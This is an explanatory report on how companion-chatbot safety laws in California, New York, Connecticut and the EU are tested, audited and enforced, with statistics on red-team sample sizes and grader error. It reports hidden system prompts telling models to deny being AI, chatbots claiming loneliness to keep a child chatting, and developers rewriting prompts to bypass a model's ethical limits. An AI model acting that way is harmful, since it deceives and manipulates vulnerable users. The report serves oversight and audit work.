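# Checking and enforcing mandatory safety requirements where AI systems meet users and other software

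## What is a deployment interface, and what is checked there?

A deployment interface is any point where an AI system in use exchanges inputs and outputs with people or other software. Examples include the chat window of a phone app and the connection a travel website uses to send text to a language model and get text back. Lawmakers have begun to write safety rules that apply at these points. Depending on the place and the product, a chatbot may have to disclose that it is a machine, point a suicidal user to a crisis line, treat children differently from adults, or mark the content it generates.

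A few such rules can be checked by opening the product and looking. Most are harder to check because several pieces of software, often controlled by different companies, together produce what appears on the screen. Any one of these programs can cause a breach while the others work as intended.

### One message, six layers

Companion chatbots are a good example. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), California's first statute on them, covers AI systems that answer in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. A second statute, Adam's Law (*SB 1119*, GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor approved in September 2026, adds duties toward children, most of which apply from July 2027.

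Suppose that in late 2027 a fifteen-year-old in California opens a companion app and types that nobody would notice if she was gone. The app belongs to a small company that rents its model from a large AI developer.

Her words first reach the app, the small company's own software, which adds the account's settings and perhaps pieces of earlier conversations before passing them on. Several duties apply here that don't depend on what the chatbot writes. For a child her age, Adam's Law sets defaults of no push notifications, no memory of past conversations, and limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these defaults.

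None of that switches on unless the app receives her age from elsewhere. *AB 1856* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) explains that from 2027 a parent can set up a device so that its operating system and app store send app developers one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, or adult. The child protections therefore depend on information controlled by a phone maker and a parent. If she is using her mother's old phone, still set up for an adult, she may get the adult version even though the chatbot has no fault. The statute lets operators avoid this by applying the child protections to everybody.

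Next the app adds its system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from the user. The app's developer writes it in advance, and the model receives it with every message. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,249 such instructions from 88 commercial products. Nearly every product had at least one that protected users, but roughly 40% also had at least one that worked against them. One instruction read "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another prohibited emotional topics and required the model to refuse, without offering support, if the user persisted. With that second instruction, even a model carefully trained to give out crisis numbers could send the girl a curt refusal.

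The next part is the model, the trained network that turns all this text into a reply. The large developer controls it, including which version is used on a given day. Its training strongly influences how it tends to respond to a message like hers.

An output filter may check the model's reply before the user sees it, and block it or add a crisis line. The filter can belong to the app's company, the model's developer or a third firm that sells moderation. Similar filters can check the user's message before it reaches the model, and they can flag harmless messages or miss dangerous ones. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imagined workplace chatbot in which an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, a third-party classifier labels the case a crisis, and a model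 writes a therapeutic reply. The employee's momentary stress leads to a formal report, although no component has obviously malfunctioned.

The screen comes last. The app's company decides how the reply looks, where the AI notice appears, and whether the crisis line is shown as a button or as grey text.

| Layer | Who controls it | A rule that can fail there | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
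| App | Operator | Time limits and memory settings for children | Most settings |
| Age signal | Parent, operating-system maker, app store | Child protections switch on | The bracket on a test phone |
| Hidden instructions | Usually the operator | No claim to be human | Nothing, unless they leak |
| Model | Provider | No encouragement of self-harm | Replies, but not the exact version |
| Output filter | Operator, provider or another supplier | Harmful replies stop here | Only its effects |
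| Screen | Operator | AI notice is clear | Everything |

Six layers is a coarse division. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists nine, including one that routes different accounts to different variants of a product. Several of the nine are partly or wholly invisible from outside.

The model is one row of the table. The system is the model plus everything the product adds to it. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act makes the same distinction, saying that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market, here the large developer. The operator is the company that makes the product available to users, here the small one. California's definition of an operator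 depends only on who makes the chatbot available, so the small company is responsible for the reply even if it never had access to the model's weights. OpenAI is both the provider and the operator of ChatGPT.

The boundary between model and system is sometimes unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that regulatory frameworks try to give model providers and system providers distinct obligations, but the terms date from older kinds of AI and fit large language models badly. A safety filter that the provider runs on its own servers, in front of a model it rents out, could plausibly count as part of the model or part of the system.

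### The same model at three interfaces

The girl used the model through a consumer product, the app or website that ordinary users see. Her app connected to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to a model and receive its outputs. Another interface connects an agent, an AI system that takes actions in other software, to whatever it acts on, such as a shop, a calendar or another company's chatbot. The European Commission notes that agents will typically count as AI systems under the AI Act because they usually have some form of interface.

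In the consumer product, the operator displays the AI notice above the chat, and that may be all the rule requires. The API has no screen, so whoever builds a product on it has to supply any notice, age check or time limit. API requests also normally carry none of the chat product's hidden instructions, and the answer comes back as raw data. A tester who asks the model through the API whether a human is replying learns how the model behaves in that setting. A model that always says it is an AI when asked through the API can still deny it inside an app whose hidden instructions require the denial.

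When an agent deals with another program, there may be no human reading. If the girl has an assistant that opens the companion app for her and reads the replies aloud, the notice appears on a page that no person looks at. If the assistant runs on a distant server, the age bracket from her phone may never reach the app either.

A finding applies to the interface where it was made. Wang and colleagues measured differences between the API and the product for three large chatbots, and company documents do little to help readers relate results from one to the other. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 13 model developers and hosting companies and found that none of it lets an outsider fully trace a published safety evaluation to the system users get.

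### What evidence a rule needs

An inspector can check the AI notice by setting a test phone to a child's age bracket, opening an account, and seeing whether the notice appears and whether a child would understand it. She also has to hold a long conversation, because Adam's Law requires the notice to recur during one. Since companies may give different accounts different versions of the product, a single check is good evidence only for that account on that day.

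Simply looking at a system cannot show whether it follows the rule against encouraging self-harm. Models can give different replies to the same words, so a single good answer proves little. The check needs to estimate the failure rate, which is the share of relevant interactions in which the system breaks the requirement. A system that fails in one of every thousand such conversations, on average, has about a 90% chance of getting through a hundred test conversations without a failure.

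Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose treating the auditing of deployed AI in general as a statistical estimate of the risk that a system violates a constraint. They acknowledge that the constraints are often missing, and give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants; the developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. The two sides defined fairness differently, so more data would not have settled the dispute. Adam's Law similarly requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm, but specifies no failure rate at which measures stop being reasonable. A measured rate is therefore evidence that someone still has to weigh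 when judging compliance.

Other duties can't be reliably checked from the conversation. Adam's Law requires operators to carry out and document a risk assessment before releasing a new companion chatbot. A chatbot from a company that skipped the assessment could behave identically to one from a company that did it, so somebody has to see the document to tell them apart. Conversations also don't reliably show how a company stores what children type or whom it shares that data with.

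Checking a single duty can require all three kinds of evidence. California's crisis rule requires operators to publish details of their protocol, which anyone can look up. It also requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and checking this takes many trial conversations. From July 2027, operators must also report how many referrals they issued in the past year, and only their own records can confirm that number.

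These differences decide what access a checker needs. An outside test, also called black-box testing, uses only the inputs and outputs available to any user. Inside access covers things users do not have, such as logs, documents, source code, model weights or internal tools. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) separates "white-box" access to the network's inner workings from "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, data and internal test results. Despite its name, "outside-the-box" access is a form of inside access. It is often more useful than white-box access for checking consumer-protection rules, because a checker cannot tell from model weights whether a required risk assessment is missing.

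*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least enough access to test a system from outside, because outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. A company's documents may describe the system it meant to build rather than the one it built.

Inside access is also incomplete because, as Neumann and Singh point out, each party in the chain generally sees only the components it manages. An auditor with full access to the small company's records would find the hidden instructions, the filter settings and the crisis protocol, but could not inspect the model, only send it requests like any other customer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove part of this problem, but the software around them can still be closed to inspection.

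### Testing, auditing, certifying, enforcing

Testing means giving the system inputs and grading the outputs. Anyone with an account can do it. The results describe how the system behaved, for example that a companion app gave no crisis referral in 7 of 200 conversations that called for one.

An audit also examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit may include tests, and it may also find that the 7 failures came from a filter update that nobody reviewed. The paper proposes audits only for companies that develop the most capable models, on the reasoning that improvements there benefit every product built on those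 models. The small company in the example would not be covered. Adam's Law, by contrast, requires the operator to undergo a child safety audit.

To certify a product or company is to declare that it meets a standard, so that others can rely on the declaration without repeating the work. Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors confidentially review a product's hidden instructions before release, and that the public see only whether the product earned its certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and they want certificates to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding. Adam's Law also uses "certify" in a different sense. It has the lead auditor certify the audit's results under penalty of perjury, which means vouching for the report, even though the report may well be unfavourable.

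Enforcing a requirement means imposing a consequence for violating it, such as an order to change the product, a payment or, in rare cases, prison. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a Shanghai court imprisoned two developers for rewriting a companion app's system prompts to bypass the model's ethical limits. Enforcement can begin without a test, an audit or a certificate. California's 2025 statute lets a person injured by a violation sue the operator directly, and a saved conversation may be the only evidence they have at the start.

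## What does the law require at the interface?

By December 2026 the European Union and twelve US states had laws on what an AI product must do when someone uses it. The EU duties are mostly in Article 50 of the AI Act and apply to many kinds of AI system, while the state laws concern companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve states require a notice that the chatbot is an AI and a crisis protocol, but that their rules on children differ widely.

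Many of these duties are only months old or start in 2027. The EU moved some of its dates in July 2026 through an amending law, the AI Omnibus (summarised in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the new statute in California replaces part of SB 243, the 2025 law, and leaves the rest in force.

| Applies from | Where | What starts |
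|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | New York | Crisis protocol and recurring notices |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 243: AI notice, crisis protocol, some protections for known minors |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Article 50: AI notice, deepfake labels, marking by newly marketed systems |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Marking by generative systems already on the market; ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
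| 1 January 2027 | New York | Ban on twelve "unsafe" features for minors, signed 28 October 2026 |
| 1 January 2027 | Connecticut | AI notice, crisis protocol, protections for minors |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Adam's Law takes effect, including the duty to determine age |
| 1 July 2027 | California | Most other duties in Adam's Law |

Hawaii's law was also in effect by September 2026, and the remaining eight states' laws start during 2027.

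California's SB 243 gave known minors a few extra protections, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Adam's Law deletes those provisions when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but their replacements don't apply until 1 July. As written, neither statute will have a rule in force for the first half of 2027 specifically about what a chatbot may say to a child, though the duties toward all users continue.

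### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Under Article 50, chatbots and other interactive systems must tell people they are dealing with AI, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. An operator that knows a user is a minor must always give the notice and repeat it in the break reminders sent every three hours. Adam's Law keeps the unconditional notice for children but replaces the three-hour interval with "periodically".

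The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is more exact about timing. If a reasonable user would think the chatbot was human, the operator must either keep a written notice on screen throughout or give one at the start of the first conversation in any 24-hour period, then at least every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. *SB 5 in Five*, an analysis by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that the hourly notice could become the default for everybody, since one interval is simpler to run than two.

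Connecticut also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. An operator that uses hidden instructions to tell the model never to disclose that it is an AI could hardly meet that duty, even with a clear notice at the top of the screen.

### Responding to a crisis

SB 243 requires operators to keep a chatbot from engaging with users unless they have a crisis protocol. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025) reports that since New York's first AI companion law took effect, operators there have had to detect suicidal messages and refer users to help.

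Later laws describe the response in more detail. Connecticut requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting a clear risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. If a user expresses such a risk again after a first referral, the next referral must follow clinical best practices. FPF points out that the act defines neither phrase, so an operator can't be sure which detection tools comply.

When an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of a child's suicide or self-harm, Adam's Law also requires it to either notify a linked parent, if this would not endanger the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a helpline. If the operator knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records in an exportable form for at least three years.

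### Children and age checks

Most state laws protect a child only once the operator knows, or has reason to know, the user's age, so a checker has to establish what the operator knew. A user who mentions her eighth-grade homework may give the operator reason to believe she is a minor, but a checker needs the operator's logs to find out whether it registered the remark.

Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable methods, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk that users reach sexually explicit features. In California, operators must either determine every user's age or give all users the child protections. The phone's age signal covers apps. For chatbots in a web browser, where there may be no signal, operators must follow the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that proposed regulations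 under that law would let operators use facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods, but not a user's own statement of age.

New York's October law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), gives operators little defence for not knowing a user's age. It defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but an operator may offer the banned features only to users who are not covered minors and whom it has cleared by a permitted age check. An operator whose product has those features therefore violates the law by leaving even an adult user unchecked. The operator can rely on a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor.

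The same law requires operators to delete the information they collect for an age check immediately afterwards, with narrow exceptions. This protects privacy, but an inspector generally can't find out later why the system cleared a particular thirteen-year-old. She can still open test accounts and see whether the check clears them.

### Outputs the law forbids

Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from doing fourteen things with children. These include encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, pressing the child to spend money to keep the relationship going, and giving praise out of proportion to the context. They also include claiming to be sentient, conscious, human or "capable of emotion".

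New York bans its twelve features outright. The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, not just companion apps, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. The banned features include flattery, statements framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. An unusually exact rule bars the chatbot from using personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. A tester could check this by mentioning an illness, coming back the next day and seeing whether the chatbot brings it up.

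Connecticut bars chatbots from using eight manipulative techniques on minors, including simulating guilt or loneliness when a child wants to leave. Several states also bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this ban to dietitians and attorneys.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. The newest covers "nudification" apps and other systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The transition period for that ban ends on 2 December 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

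### Marking generated content

Article 50 requires the provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-detectable form. It also requires the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses the system professionally, to tell the public when publishing a deepfake or certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest. A deployer can therefore break the law by publishing a deepfake image without a visible label, even if the image carries the provider's hidden mark.

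Nobody has to retroactively mark content generated before 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. An unmarked picture found online is therefore weak evidence of a violation until a checker shows which system made it and when.

According to FPF, Connecticut's rule is narrower. It covers publicly accessible generative systems with more than a million monthly users and requires data about a file's origin that is difficult to remove or tamper with.

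### What one bad transcript proves

If a parent brings an inspector a saved conversation in which something went wrong, its value as evidence of a violation depends heavily on how the legislature worded the duty.

The one-hour session limit in Adam's Law is the easiest to check. A timestamped transcript showing a child chatting for eighty minutes without a break nearly proves a violation, but the inspector still has to confirm that the child protections applied to the account and that no parent had changed the default. The statute, in the text on GovBuddy, also doesn't define a "continuous usage session", so it is unclear whether a child who puts the phone down for three minutes has started a new one.

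If the law requires "reasonable measures", a transcript of a bad output proves only that the measures failed once. It doesn't reliably identify a careless operator, because a careful operator's chatbot can also fail, and a careless operator can go months without anyone saving a bad transcript. The inspector needs to know what the operator did to prevent the output, how often it happens anyway, and what more the operator could reasonably have done. One transcript is a good reason to ask those questions, and it could prove much more if the operator turns out to have instructed the chatbot to behave that way.

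A ban on products "capable of" harm reverses this. If the chatbot encouraged self-harm once, the transcript proves it is capable of doing so. The only remaining question is whether the operator could reasonably have foreseen this, which is hard to deny because a language model can produce almost any text. Precautions would help the operator only if they made the harm unforeseeable.

No state in this group has such a ban for chatbots in force or due to take effect. Connecticut's act as passed doesn't contain one, although DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) quotes one from the bill and Tobey and colleagues still attributed it to the state in September. The act requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" but doesn't name the standards, so a transcript proves about as little as it does in California. If most companies' safeguards are weak, an operator might satisfy the act with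 weak safeguards of its own.

California nearly adopted the stricter wording in AB 1064, a 2025 bill that would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it because the prohibitions were so broad that they might have kept children from using conversational chatbots at all. His objection is reasonable, since a prosecutor would have had to prove so little. Adam's Law grew out of that veto and a later ballot proposal that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media made and then abandoned, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

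If the law requires an operator to maintain and publish a protocol, checking that it was published doesn't require a transcript. If the chatbot ignores a suicidal message, one transcript can't show whether the operator had no working protocol or had one that missed this message. Repeated misses of the same kind would be much stronger evidence that the published protocol doesn't describe the product.

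### A chatbot tells a child that it has feelings

In late 2027, when all these laws apply, the fifteen-year-old with the companion app writes that she has to stop and do her homework. The chatbot replies that it gets lonely when she leaves. This example assumes that her age is not in dispute and that she lives in whichever state's law is at issue.

| Wording | Does it cover the reply? | What someone must still show |
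|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable measures" (Adam's Law) | Very likely, as a claim to be "capable of emotion" | The operator's measures fell short of reasonable |
| Outright ban (New York) | Yes, as an output "suggesting" human emotions | The reply came from a "design feature" |
| "Industry standards" (Connecticut) | Yes, because she was trying to leave | The technique was intended to prolong the chat, and the operator's measures fell below industry standards |
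| "Capable of" ban (Connecticut's earlier bill) | Not by itself, since the list didn't include feelings | Had it been listed: only that the capability was reasonably foreseeable |
| Published protocol (SB 243) | No, unless the conversation also involves suicide or self-harm | Nothing in the reply bears on this duty |
| One-hour limit (Adam's Law) | No | Only the length of the session matters |

Small changes in the conversation change the answers. If the girl asks out of curiosity whether the chatbot has feelings, and it says yes, Connecticut's clause about leaving no longer applies, but California's and New York's clauses still do. If the chatbot says nobody knows whether systems like it feel anything, that is probably not a claim under Adam's Law, but a New York prosecutor might argue that it suggests emotions. New York's wording also covers fictional characters, so a role-play that the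 girl asked for is no obvious excuse.

The New York case would probably depend on the meaning of "design feature". The operator could argue that a stray sentence from a model is an accident. The attorney general could answer that the law covers features that generate such outputs "at any point" in an interaction. No court has ruled on this, since the law doesn't take effect until January. Instructions telling the chatbot to say it misses its users would largely settle the question in New York and in the other two states.

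What must be proved also depends on who brings the case. In California, a public prosecutor doesn't have to show that the reply hurt the girl, but if her family sued over emotional harm, they would have to show serious emotional distress.

### Precise rules and open standards

Precise rules are attractive because the operator and the inspector can run the same test and expect the same answer. A small company without a legal department can build a one-hour timer, but it can't easily work out whether its measures are reasonable and may not find out until someone sues.

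Precise rules are also easier to follow in letter but not in spirit. An operator could end each session at fifty-nine minutes and let the child start another immediately, until she reaches the two-hour daily limit. She can then switch to a competitor's chatbot, because the limit counts only the operator's own. Specific numbers also go out of date quickly, and California's three-hour reminder for minors will have lasted exactly one year.

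An open standard can cover harms that nobody thought to list. The risk assessment in Adam's Law must consider, among other things, "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". If chatbots later cause such harm in a new way, the legislature won't need to amend the statute for the assessment to cover it.

Industry groups objected to this phrase. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter about an earlier version of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and four other associations called the test incredibly difficult to interpret. They argued that companies, auditors and courts would have to imagine how a hypothetical child of a given age and stage of development would react to a chatbot's output, although children differ enormously in resilience and support at home. The groups also complained that the bill didn't define "periodically",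 so an operator couldn't know how many notices it had missed.

The final statute reflects some of their suggestions. It ties privacy harm and discrimination to existing state and federal law, as the letter had recommended, but it keeps the reasonable child standard and the word "periodically".

The objection seems stronger for testing than for lawsuits. Courts are used to asking what a reasonable person would think, and SB 243's general notice rule depends on that question. A court also considers a particular child and conversation. A tester with five thousand transcripts has to sort them into harmful and harmless, and two competent testers could apply the phrase in good faith and report quite different failure rates.

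An outright ban has the same problem if its terms are vague. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, as saying that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Read literally, the law could forbid a homework helper from telling a child that she asked a great question, since that is flattery, or that *Hamlet* is better than *Macbeth*, since that is an opinion. An inspector would find violations in almost any product and have to choose which to take seriously.

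Regulators can supply some of the missing detail without a new statute. New York's attorney general may issue rules under the October law and add to the list of banned features. Colorado's proposed rules for its chatbot law came out in August 2026. The European Commission adopted Article 50 guidelines on 20 July, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on meeting the article's transparency duties. Such rules are easier to revise than a statute and could eventually give testers a usable definition of flattery.

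## How can an inspector test an AI system from outside?

Until regulators supply such definitions, anyone who tests a chatbot from outside has to write their own. California's crisis rule is a useful example of how to run such a test, because researchers in 2026 measured almost exactly the behaviour it requires.

### Writing the pass mark

SB 243 requires a referral to crisis services when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Before a tester can grade a conversation against this requirement, she has to settle questions it leaves open, such as whether "I wish I could disappear" expresses a suicidal thought, whether the referral must come in the very next reply, and whether "please talk to someone you trust" is a referral. She should write down her answers before the first conversation, because afterwards she may be tempted to pick the ones that give a more striking result.

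A tester can honestly report very different failure rates for the same chatbot, depending on how many instances of harmful behaviour make a conversation count as a failure. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran 960 conversations between simulated users in crisis and popular chatbots, looking for nine kinds of harmful behaviour. The safest chatbot was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. At least one instance of harmful behaviour occurred in 46.7% of its conversations, but five or more occurred in only 10%.

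Each duty also needs its own criterion. In one of these conversations, xAI's chatbot Grok referred a simulated 13-year-old to two crisis lines and, in the same reply, affirmed her wish to vanish. That reply passes a test for referrals but might well fail one for encouraging self-harm.

### Accounts and users

The tester needs accounts that the product will treat like any other customer's. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five companion apps on factory-reset phones, using accounts that nobody could trace to the researchers. This kept the researchers' personal data out of the results. Such a setup also makes it harder for a company to recognise a tester.

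To test a rule about children, an inspector needs two accounts that are identical except that one has a child's age bracket and the other an adult's. If the system treats both the same, either the operator protects everybody or the child protections aren't working, and the inspector can usually tell which from the replies.

Changing only one thing at a time in a test is hard. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined tweets in African American English that paid workers had rewritten in standard English. The workers had often removed the swearing too, so a chatbot that responds worse to the originals may be reacting to the swear words and not the dialect. Harvey and colleagues recommend writing new messages for the product under test. When they did this with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, it gave worse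 answers to people writing in minority dialects of English, and typos widened the gap. A crisis test written in tidy adult prose could therefore miss failures that a fifteen-year-old typing in a hurry would encounter.

### Holding the conversation

Tests that use single messages are easy to run but miss failures that build up over a conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored 810 conversations with nine chatbots and found that replies became more concerning as the conversations went on.

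Typing thousands of long conversations by hand is impractical, so both teams had a language model play the user. The tester gives this simulated user a profile, and it writes each message in response to the chatbot's last one. Weilnhammer and colleagues built 30 profiles by pairing each of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with each of six things the user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. Doctors who read samples of the messages rated their realism at 4.15 out of 5 on average. Liao and colleagues used conversations of 20 turns, because in pilot runs most had stopped developing by about turn 15.

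An inspector can instead use a fixed script, which gives every chatbot identical messages. This makes comparison easier, but by the fifth message the scripted user may be answering something the chatbot never said. A simulated user avoids that problem but makes the test less controlled. A warm, agreeable chatbot may lead the simulated user to say more alarming things than a cautious one would, so that the two products are tested on different conversations.

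### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose that every conversation has the same chance *p* of breaking the rule, independently of the others. The chance that *n* conversations in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out what a clean run rules out, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which she would see such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

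If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to published sets of harmful prompts. A system that fails on one prompt in a thousand would still get a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, about 73% of the time.

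| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible (95% bound) | Chance that a system failing 1 in 1,000 gets a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Practically none |

A tester needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. If each conversation has 20 turns and the app takes ten seconds to reply, the test takes nearly ten weeks of continuous chatting on one account, and the operator may have updated the product by the end. A single failure raises the number of conversations needed to about 47,000.

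*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a well-trained model may produce an unsafe output only once in a million attempts. Ruling out a failure that rare would take three million trials without an unsafe output. The paper proposes predicting, for each prompt, a lower bound on how many responses the model will give before an unsafe one appears. That could help a tester focus her trials on the riskiest prompts, but the bound's reliability depends on the data behind the prediction.

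Showing that a system is bad takes much less testing than showing that it is safe. If an app fails to give a referral in nine conversations out of ten, a tester will know within an afternoon that something is wrong. An outside test is therefore more useful to a prosecutor than to a company that wants to prove its product safe.

### Why real tests prove less than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble users' real conversations with the product. Neither assumption holds for the tests described here.

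Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each profile three times against each chatbot, and the risk scores of these repeats correlated at 0.75. If a chatbot handles a lonely, manic user badly once, it will probably do so again. Repeats help a tester learn about that profile but add little information about other users. As a rough guide, *m* repeats with a correlation of *r* carry as much information about users in general as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent conversations. At 0.75, three repeats count as 1.2 independent conversations, and ten count as 1.3. Repeats on a single chatbot probably lose less information than this, because the 0.75 partly reflects differences between the nine chatbots. Still, a tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 among all users needs many more than six profiles, even if 30,000 conversations built from those six show no failures.

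Earlier trials can also affect later ones through the app's memory. If the app remembers a crisis from yesterday's test, today's conversation is a continuation, so the tester has to use a new account or clear the memory before each trial.

An inspector's test can also give a misleading failure rate if its mix of conversations differs from the mix in actual use. Suppose a chatbot fails 20% of the time with users who have a suicide plan and 2% of the time with users who have suicidal thoughts but no plan. A test split evenly between the two gives a failure rate of 11%. If only one in twenty real crisis conversations involves a plan, the rate in actual use is 2.9%. The inspector can learn the real mix only from the operator's logs.

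Weilnhammer and colleagues went further from ordinary use by instructing their simulated users to try to draw out unsafe replies. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting scores don't measure the share of real conversations that go wrong. That share could be lower for typical users and higher for kinds of people the profiles left out.

### Who grades the replies?

A grader is the person or program that decides whether a conversation broke the rule. When there are thousands of transcripts, the grader is usually a language model. If failures are rare, its mistakes can outnumber them.

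If 10 of 10,000 conversations break the rule, the true failure rate is 0.1%. A grader that catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations will flag about 10 real failures and about 100 harmless conversations. A tester who counts flags will report a failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and a journalist who opens a flagged transcript at random will have about one chance in eleven of finding a violation.

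She could subtract the expected false flags, but she would need to know the grader's error rate very precisely. If she believes the grader wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, her corrected estimate doubles to 0.2%. If she believes 1.1%, the estimate falls below zero. Measuring the error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take around 40,000 harmless conversations that people had already graded.

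The better solution is for people to read all 110 flagged conversations, which is a few days' work. This removes most of the false flags but can't recover failures the grader missed. To estimate how many the grader misses, the tester can add transcripts she already knows are violations and see what share it catches.

Grader error matters far less when failures are common. If half of the 10,000 conversations broke the rule, the same grader would flag about 4,750 real failures and only 50 harmless conversations.

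Human readers are also an imperfect standard. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate how concerning the chatbots' replies were. The correlation between two doctors rating the same exchange was only 0.41, slightly below the 0.49 between a doctor and the automated grader. In a study by Rauh and colleagues, human annotators looking for manipulative design disagreed on about 6% of cases overall and 12% in the open-ended category. Many of those disagreements were about when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation, which a court would also have to decide.

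Two automated graders agreed with each other much better, at 0.91 on whole conversations, but they could both be making the same mistakes. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that models gave their own outputs milder scores than other models gave them, so a tester should avoid grading a chatbot with the model that runs it.

Liao and colleagues used a single grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used, but their review doesn't show how accurately it applied them. Two of the six rejected the original definition of "substituting professional care", the harmful behaviour that the grader found most often in companion apps when users had a suicide plan. The study's figures on crisis referrals are probably more reliable, since it is easier to tell whether a reply points to a crisis service.

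### Keeping evidence that a court can use

A tester usually can't repeat a failure on demand in front of a judge. Companies update companion apps without announcing version numbers, as Liao and colleagues note, so the system that broke the rule may no longer exist by the time of a trial. The court has to rely on the tester's recording of the failure instead.

A screen recording is better than copied text because it also captures the AI notice, the placement of any crisis line and the time. The tester should also record the app version, the location and the account's age setting. To guard against a later accusation of tampering, she can compute a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. She can then deposit the hashes with someone independent on the same day.

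The inspector also has to keep records of the conversations in which nothing went wrong. A defence lawyer will ask how many there were, because seven missed referrals in 10 conversations is a much higher failure rate than seven in 10,000. She should keep the written criterion, the instructions to the simulated user and the grader's notes in the same file, and someone who ran the test should be available to testify.

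### What recent tests found

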